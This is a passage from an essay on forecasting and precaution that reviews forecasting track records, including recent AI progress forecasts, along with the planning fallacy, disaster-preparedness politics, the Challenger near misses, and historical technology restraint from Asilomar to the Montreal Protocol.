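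A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists know how to recognise, whereas a border may move because of a war that nobody had planned a year earlier. The nuclear forecasters were also judging who would acquire a weapon that had existed for decades, so they did not have to predict a discovery. Their success is therefore compatible with Popper's argument, and is better evidence of how well people can foresee the spread of a known technology than of how well they can foresee the invention of a new one.

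The evidence is thin even for that. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, of the countries on the list, became declared nuclear powers. The 1988 group included just four nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, but the forecasters were also at a disadvantage because they spent only about a minute on each country. Averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy, and helped most with forecasts 25 years ahead.

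The study is least informative about the rare catastrophes that matter most for precaution. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the others put it at 18 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists had given that outcome an 89 per cent chance and the others 82 per cent, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should now favour the specialists' by only about 52 to 48. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse.

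### Forecasts of AI

AI develops so fast that people can check some forecasts within months. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own:

| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's forecast) | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
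| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's forecast) | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
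| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

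Most of these misses stem from faster progress in AI since 2024, so they are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated test scores as if they rose by equal steps, when a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, just as a rise from 10 to 20 is.

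Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The median forecasts were too low on two other tests. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6, and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 points below the result.

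The failure of superforecasters is a problem for anyone who relies on their general record. In world politics, predicting little change is usually right. In Tetlock's study, 65 per cent of estimates were zero, and most of those were right. The same habit produces bad forecasts when a technology doubles every few months. Clancy preferred the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk to those of specialists. The superforecasters' record on AI is a weak reason to give the specialists somewhat more weight, because people can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

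Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly AI would change things. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiology would no longer be a profession. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that hospitals ordered more scans as they became cheaper to read, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who only read scans and never talked to patients. About a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval, so he foresaw the technology much better than its effect on employment.

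Townhall, a conservative website, concludes that people who know so little about the future should not regulate AI. But someone who opposes regulation because AI will mostly raise productivity is also forecasting, with no better record.

### Dates that keep moving

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public, so its record shows how stable a careful estimate can be. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. At the end of that year it released a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and giving a new date of "around 2030". In January 2026, the project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*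 that such press reports contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo had already expected a date later than 2027 when the scenario came out, so his forecast changed less than the headlines suggested.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, bringing forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the AI Futures Project shortened its dates slightly and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It had been wrong about the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by then, and about how prominent AI would become in surveys of public concern.

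In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced a much larger change. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest of the group, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

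The main reason was a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI was now advancing at Anthropic about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself, though the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Under even the project's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at double that pace, but the range METR gave would put it anywhere from 16 months to about three years away, even if the pace never changes again.

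Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company withheld the most important evidence from the published version because it might help competitors. The estimate also relies on well-specified tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests favour tasks a machine can mark, and that real work is messier. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the test results would have predicted if extrapolated. The estimate and the OpenAI finding could both be right if AI speeds up the easily checked parts of research far more than the rest. The forecast for 2027 would then depend on how much of the remaining work is hard to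 check.

Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Also in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to just under 30.

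A broader panel gives much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of experts and superforecasters on when AI will outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but that report alone is unlikely to close a gap of about twenty years.

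Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The year before, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Some of the gap between the two forecasts may come from the wording of the questions, and companies might take some time to adopt machines that can do every job. But a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view to report.

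AI systems now make forecasts too. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language models on its ForecastBench test, but that the models were on course to catch up in about a year. No language model has existed long enough for anyone to score its ten-year forecasts, so even a model that beats every superforecaster over a few months has no record at that range. Researchers can't easily test models on old questions either, because the training data usually includes the outcomes. AI forecasters should be most useful for frequent short-range estimates, such as how soon an indicator will reach the level that triggers a prepared response.

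### What precaution needs to know

Different precautions depend on different parts of a forecast. To justify funding research into safeguards, a government may need to know only that a technology will become more powerful or more common. Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting such trends. Kahn and Wiener foresaw cheap communication and computers in every business, and even those who most underestimated AI expected it to improve.

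Inspections and screening also require some idea of what the harm will be. Apart from the questions about nuclear weapons, these studies scored forecasts of inventions, test results and political events, so they provide limited evidence about how well people foresee harms. The nuclear specialists' success suggests that people can foresee a danger when they understand how it arises and can watch it develop. People who disliked the dust from early cars could not have foreseen smog in this way, because nobody yet knew the chemistry that produces it. A government can therefore plan for AI that helps people make known types of weapon, but should also expect harms that nobody has foreseen.

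Forecasts of the size of technological change have been useful over short periods. The AI forecasts in Todd's table that missed by the most were too low by a factor of about two or three. An error that large is serious for an investor but might not change a safety inspector's plans. Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how wrong a forecast of them can be. Over longer periods, small errors about the growth rate compound. A technology that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold, so a forecaster who is unsure which rate is right doesn't know even the order of magnitude.

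Forecasts of exact dates have the weakest record. Some have been too early and others too late, so a planner cannot correct them by always adding or subtracting a few years. This is a problem for any policy that depends on a precise schedule. In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launching superintelligence ranged from nothing to almost ten years depending on how fast safety research progressed, and nobody has a record of forecasting that speed. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring a technology from dangerous sectors until a set date, which has a similar weakness. A government could reduce this weakness by lifting the bar when it has specific evidence of safety.

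Early preparation can work with a rough range of dates. Suppose a dangerous technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 20 years from now, and preparing for it takes five years. A government that starts today has an 83 per cent chance of finishing in time (15/18). If it waits three years for a better forecast, the chance falls to 67 per cent (12/18). Waiting makes sense only if the better forecast would save enough money or prevent enough mistakes to make up for the lower chance. Mowshowitz says a plan should not fail if the critical events come later than expected, so the government also needs to be able to maintain its preparations for 20 years. The five-year figure is itself a forecast, and planners tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. If preparation takes eight years, starting today also gives a 67 per cent chance.

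## Can plans be protected from predictable human error?

Planners can misjudge the future, for example by allowing five years for preparations that take eight. People also fail to act on dangers they have judged correctly. Engineers had known for years about damage to the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Better foresight can prevent this kind of disaster only if the people in charge act on it.

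Many of these errors tend to go in the same direction each time, so planners have a chance to allow for them.

### Why projects run late

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their theses. Each student gave three predictions of when they would submit:

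| Prediction | Average | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27 days | 11 per cent |
| Best estimate | 34 days | 30 per cent |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 49 days | 49 per cent |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 64 per cent longer than their best estimates and a week longer than their worst-case estimates. This average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

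The estimates were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did. A supervisor who knew that earlier students had taken 64 per cent longer than they predicted could have multiplied each new estimate by 1.64 and been about right on average. This correction would not have been possible if the students had been early as often as they were late.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of work. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 7 per cent past experience and only 3 per cent what might go wrong. When students explained why an earlier project had been late, they tended to blame something temporary. A student whose computer broke last term has no particular reason to expect it to break again, but something else may go wrong.

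Large projects have similar problems. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found in 2002 that, on average, rail projects cost 45 per cent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more, as *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports. Flyvbjerg has since assembled records of more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 per cent of them went over budget, over schedule or both. Thought Economics quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that only 0.5 per cent met both and delivered the promised benefits.

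The 91.5 per cent includes projects that were only slightly late, so the average overruns are a better guide to how much planners should add to their estimates. Optimism may not be the only cause of overruns. Buehler and colleagues point out that people who want a project may deliberately understate its cost to win approval.

Honest estimates can also produce overruns. Suppose two firms bid to build a bridge that would cost either of them £100 million, and each is equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million. If the government always accepts the lower bid, that bid will average £90 million, so the bridge will cost an average of £10 million more than the winning bid even though neither firm is biased.

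### Correcting the estimate

Planners can use reference class forecasting to correct for overruns without knowing which of these causes was responsible. They find similar completed projects and work out how far each exceeded its original estimate. They then raise the new estimate enough to have the chance they want of staying within budget.

The encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting* describes a Scottish project with a basic estimate of about £255 million. Reviewers calculated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of covering the cost, and that £400 million had an 80 per cent chance. They thought both figures were probably too low, because the standard allowances apply to projects that are ready to build and this one was at an earlier stage.

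A ministry that builds a hundred roads can budget for the average overrun, because roads that cost less than expected will offset those that cost more. A country preparing for a single technological transition can't average out its errors this way, so it has more reason to choose a larger margin.

The method has done fairly well in practice. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it against the most common forecasting methods on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for cost and time. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared Britain, which used the method, with the United States, which did not. Britain beat its target probability of completing projects within budget by 12 per cent, while the United States fell 17 per cent short.

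The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. A larger budget is also easier to stay within, so Park's result is evidence of better estimates rather than cheaper construction.

Underestimated costs are harder to correct for when the technology is new. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists allowances to add to cost estimates, which range from 3 to 44 per cent for standard civil engineering but from 10 to 200 per cent for developing IT systems. An IT system with an estimated cost of £10 million might therefore need £11 million to £30 million. To set an allowance for an AI project, planners would first have to agree on which earlier projects resemble it.

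People also resist applying their own experience. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and asked when they would finish it. Before answering, some students recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, while others recalled this and described how the new one might follow the same pattern.

| | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
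|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29 per cent | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38 per cent | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and applied them to the new one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60 per cent | 1.9 days |

Recalling past experience made little difference to students' predictions until they had to connect it to the task in front of them. Making that connection removed the optimism on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. A government could use this correction to set a realistic average timetable for many projects, but it still wouldn't know which ones would be late.

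Training improves people's forecasts modestly. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Some received about an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the record of similar events and update an estimate as news arrives. The project's researchers reported that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with untrained forecasters. Working in teams also helped somewhat.

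A 10 per cent improvement would reduce a score of 0.20 to 0.18. For an event that happened, this is equivalent to raising the forecast from 55 to 58 per cent. That is a good result for an hour's work, but it would not fix a badly mistaken plan. Most of the questions were also about world events over the following months, and the forecasters had no project of their own to defend. Even superforecasters later underestimated AI progress.

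A correction can also lose its effect once people know about it. If a reviewer always adds 40 per cent, a department that wants its project approved can submit a lower estimate. It can also argue that its project resembles only the most successful earlier ones. Someone with no stake in the decision should therefore choose which earlier projects to use for comparison, before seeing which choice would favour the department's project.

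### Who gets credit for preparation?

Even with an accurate forecast, a government may not spend money on a danger expected after the next election. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no detectable effect on the vote.

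Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage by about $49.4 million over one four-year election cycle, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar after including later savings and allowing for interest and the defences wearing out.

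The $15 is an average, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. If governments pay for the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less. The estimate also comes from comparing counties over time rather than from an experiment, though the basic finding that preparedness reduces damage held up when they measured it in several ways.

The federal government nevertheless spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that preparedness received 3 per cent of disaster spending from 1985 to 2010. Other, less extreme estimates put relief spending at two to fifteen times prevention spending.

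Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters don't care about the future. Voters were no more responsive to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years. They rewarded relief paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared benefits, such as clearing debris. They may have been responding to money they received personally, which projects such as flood walls do not provide.

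For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. Most also supported spending more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes.

Survey respondents can support higher taxes without having to pay them, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to pay for prevention passed as often as other measures. Their findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters favour prevention but seldom hear who paid for it. A politician may get no attention for having strengthened a flood wall ten years before it keeps a town dry, whereas handing out relief after a flood gets a politician on the news.

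Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If so, telling voters about preparations, and telling politicians what voters want, might do more good than trying to make either group think further ahead. Nobody has yet shown that this information would change how much governments spend.

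### Near misses and Challenger

People can also draw the wrong lesson from success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not.

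Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In a later study reported by Newswise, both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less hurricane insurance after a near miss, and some bought none.

A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but a near miss can be much stronger evidence of danger. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe design fails on 1 per cent of flights and has a near miss on 2 per cent. A dangerous one fails on 10 per cent and has a near miss on 20 per cent. If the engineer learns only that the rocket returned, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 to about 48 per cent. If they also learn that it had a near miss, the probability rises to about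 91 per cent. An organisation that records both kinds of flight simply as "successful" loses this evidence of danger.

Something like this happened with Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, but all 24 missions before Challenger's last had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how technical experts repeatedly redefined such unexpected problems as normal. Each safe return with damaged seals made the damage easier to accept on the next flight.

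The night before the launch was unusually cold, and cold makes the rubber less able to spring back into shape. Allan McDonald, who worked for the company that made the boosters, raised concerns about launching. Vice quotes the official inquiry's finding that NASA told him this was not his concern and that it would pass on his views "in advisory capacity". McDonald refused to sign the launch approval, so his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it.

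NASA therefore had both a warning and a person willing to act on it. The signature requirement did not stop the launch, because a more senior person could sign instead. A stronger safeguard would have given someone outside the chain of command the power to delay the launch until the engineers had tested the seals in the cold. This person would sometimes have delayed safe flights, but a few days' delay would have done far less harm than the loss of the crew and the spacecraft.

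Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Engineers worry about many parts that never fail, and investigators concentrate on the warning that proved right. But NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights. Vaughan finds that NASA gradually came to accept warning signs before both disasters, so the first disaster had not ended the practice.

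Better leadership may help protect plans from human error. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Recognising near misses helps only if people then fix the faults, and the analysis did not establish that accidents became rarer.

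### Do commitments made in advance work?

Triggers are based on the idea that if people ignore warnings under pressure, they could decide what to do before the pressure arrives. Little direct evidence shows that this works, though the experiment with the computer assignment offers some. The half of the students given a one-week deadline finished in 4.3 days on average, while the half given two weeks finished in 9.1. By contrast, the prompt that made students' predictions more realistic did not change when they finished.

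Unlike better forecasts, which changed only people's expectations, deadlines changed their behavior. But the researchers had set the deadlines, and students who missed them lost course credit. A government or company that makes a commitment to itself can usually change it, as some AI companies have done. An hour's homework is also a poor model for a decision that may cost billions.

A commitment is more likely to hold if breaking it requires someone else's agreement or brings an immediate penalty. For example, a legislature could require a laboratory to stop a dangerous experiment when an agreed fault appears, and let it restart only with an independent inspector's approval. The laboratory might respond by searching less carefully for the fault, so the inspector would also need access to its records. The laboratory could also try to influence who becomes the inspector. Each protection gives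 people who dislike the result something new to work around, which is a reason to choose a few that outsiders can easily check.

### Errors in both directions

These biases can also make people too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long other students would take to finish a task, the observers overestimated the time. A regulator judging a company's safety work from outside may be too pessimistic for similar reasons, just as the company may be too optimistic.

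Near misses can also make people more careful. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes near misses that people see as disasters avoided from those they see as disasters that almost happened. If trees stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may decide that the house is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. People who take the second view are more likely to protect themselves next time. Whether they overreact depends on how likely another mudslide is, which they cannot judge from the experience alone. A government frightened by a story about a new technology could likewise decide against a risk worth taking.

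A common objection to precaution is that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes research that found the false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. Two storms are not much evidence, but they suggest that a government can sometimes be wrong about a danger without losing the public's trust.

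Correcting for optimism can support either side. Suppose a government expects a dangerous technology in six years and thinks it can prepare in four, leaving two years to spare. If its preparations overrun by the same proportion as the students' theses did, they will take about 6.6 years, so it should already have started.

Suppose the government is considering a one-year pause for safety research. Each year of delay costs 10 units, and the finished research would prevent 15 units of harm. The pause looks worthwhile, but if the research overruns by the same proportion, the delay will cost 16.4 units. The government would then do better not to pause unless it can speed up the research or do some of it beforehand. Supporters of the technology need to make a similar adjustment, because large projects also tend to deliver less than promised. Conversable Economist (2021) describes a sample of 2,062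 public investments in 104 countries that Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester assembled to measure errors in both costs and benefits. If the technology's benefits are smaller than promised, each year of delay costs less than 10 units, and the pause may be worthwhile despite the overrun.

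## Has deliberate restraint changed the course of a technology?

A government can work out that a pause is worthwhile and still be unable to bring one about. People have tried to hold back many technologies, with very different results. The useful questions about each case are what people knew and when, who had to agree, what they gave up by holding back, whether anyone could verify the restraint, and what would probably have happened without it.

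### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the first alarm to the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, said in a course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was horrified, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the plan.

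Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped to copy animal genes in bacteria, which made the danger seem much closer. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would create self-copying DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that this was the first voluntary moratorium in science and that everyone observed it.

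In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. Time's *Doomsday* reports that lawyers lectured them on their legal responsibilities if an accident happened. The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

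This restraint required little sacrifice, because the general pause lasted only about seven months. It was also fairly easy to organise, because few laboratories had the necessary skills and most of them relied on public money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the researchers belonged to a small, close network. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly have published the results.

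Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and argued that owning the patent would help keep the technique's use safe. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, and finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during such races.

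The scientists at Asilomar also left biological weapons out of their discussion. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, suggests that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have improved the discussion had he been there. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it was soon using genetic engineering to develop them in secret. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered the programme.

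Without the moratorium, biologists would probably have done the same experiments a little sooner and less carefully. The disasters they feared never happened. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this could mean they managed the risk well or were lucky. It could also mean that the danger was never serious.

### Nuclear weapons

Time magazine found only one precedent for the biologists' appeal, a 1939 attempt by physicists to keep their research secret. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. The plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused. In the spring of 1939 the group published evidence that splitting uranium releases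 extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard's American colleagues then saw no point in withholding the same finding.

American journals began to hold back papers on nuclear fission in 1940, after the war had started. This kept some useful measurements from German physicists, but the secrecy also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

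The Americans believed they were in a race with Germany, but Clifford points out that Germany had abandoned its programme as early as 1942. The United States had no way of checking, so it hurried for about two years to beat a competitor that had dropped out. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944.

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international body that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from the uranium mines onwards. It could punish violations, and no country would have a veto. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither government trusted the other enough to take the first risk. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

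Governments later settled for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without them promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. The five countries that already had them promised to share civilian technology and to negotiate about disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

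Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If so, at least 22 of these programmes left no country with nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason, since the weapons were expensive and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own. Sandberg thinks political pressure mattered more than the law. He adds that nobody could keep the basic science secret, but governments could restrict access to materials and key components.

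Inspection has sometimes failed. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Restraint has probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, but it did not stop nuclear weapons from being developed, and the treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear explosion.

### Leaded petrol

Szilard and Berg tried to act before anyone had been hurt, but officials allowed leaded petrol to be sold even after people had died making its additive. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or burning fuel unevenly. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places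 banned the fuel.

The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in May 1925, when the US Surgeon General held a public hearing. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. Industry representatives replied that the fuel was essential to progress and that nobody had shown it to harm motorists. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent about seven months on the question and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that some damage might take longer to appear and recommended further research, which the government did not pay for.

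Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists, including Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead, did most of the research. The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits. Average blood lead levels in Americans fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021, some 96 years after the hearing, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

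This history doesn't fit the dilemma of control. In 1925 officials had good reason to suspect harm, only a few companies made the additive, and sales had already stopped. Ethanol also prevented knocking, though it was less profitable because nobody could patent it. The committee asked critics for proof of harm and left the research to the people who profited from the product. If it had instead made the companies prove over several years that exhaust was safe, refiners would probably have used ethanol or more expensive petrol.

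### CFCs

In 1928 Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators and later went into spray cans and foam. This time nobody could have given a good warning, because nobody yet knew how CFCs do harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

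Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but consumers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them in 1978. The ban was easy because other propellants were available. Manufacturers opposed wider limits for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, dropped its opposition and supported an international agreement.

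In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the agreement was precautionary. As the evidence grew stronger, governments replaced the target with a complete phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries financial reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to sign, and from 1990 rich countries helped poorer ones pay for alternatives. Manufacturers could earn money by selling substitutes. Verification was unusually good because scientists can measure the gases anywhere in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were higher than they should have been. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

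In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which the use of CFCs and similar gases kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning to the protocol. The delay was manageable partly because world output of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974, as reduced use in spray cans offset growth elsewhere. The gases still accumulated in the air, but the industry that governments had to control was no larger. A technology that doubled every year would have grown about 8,000-fold (2^13) in the same time.

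### Mirror life

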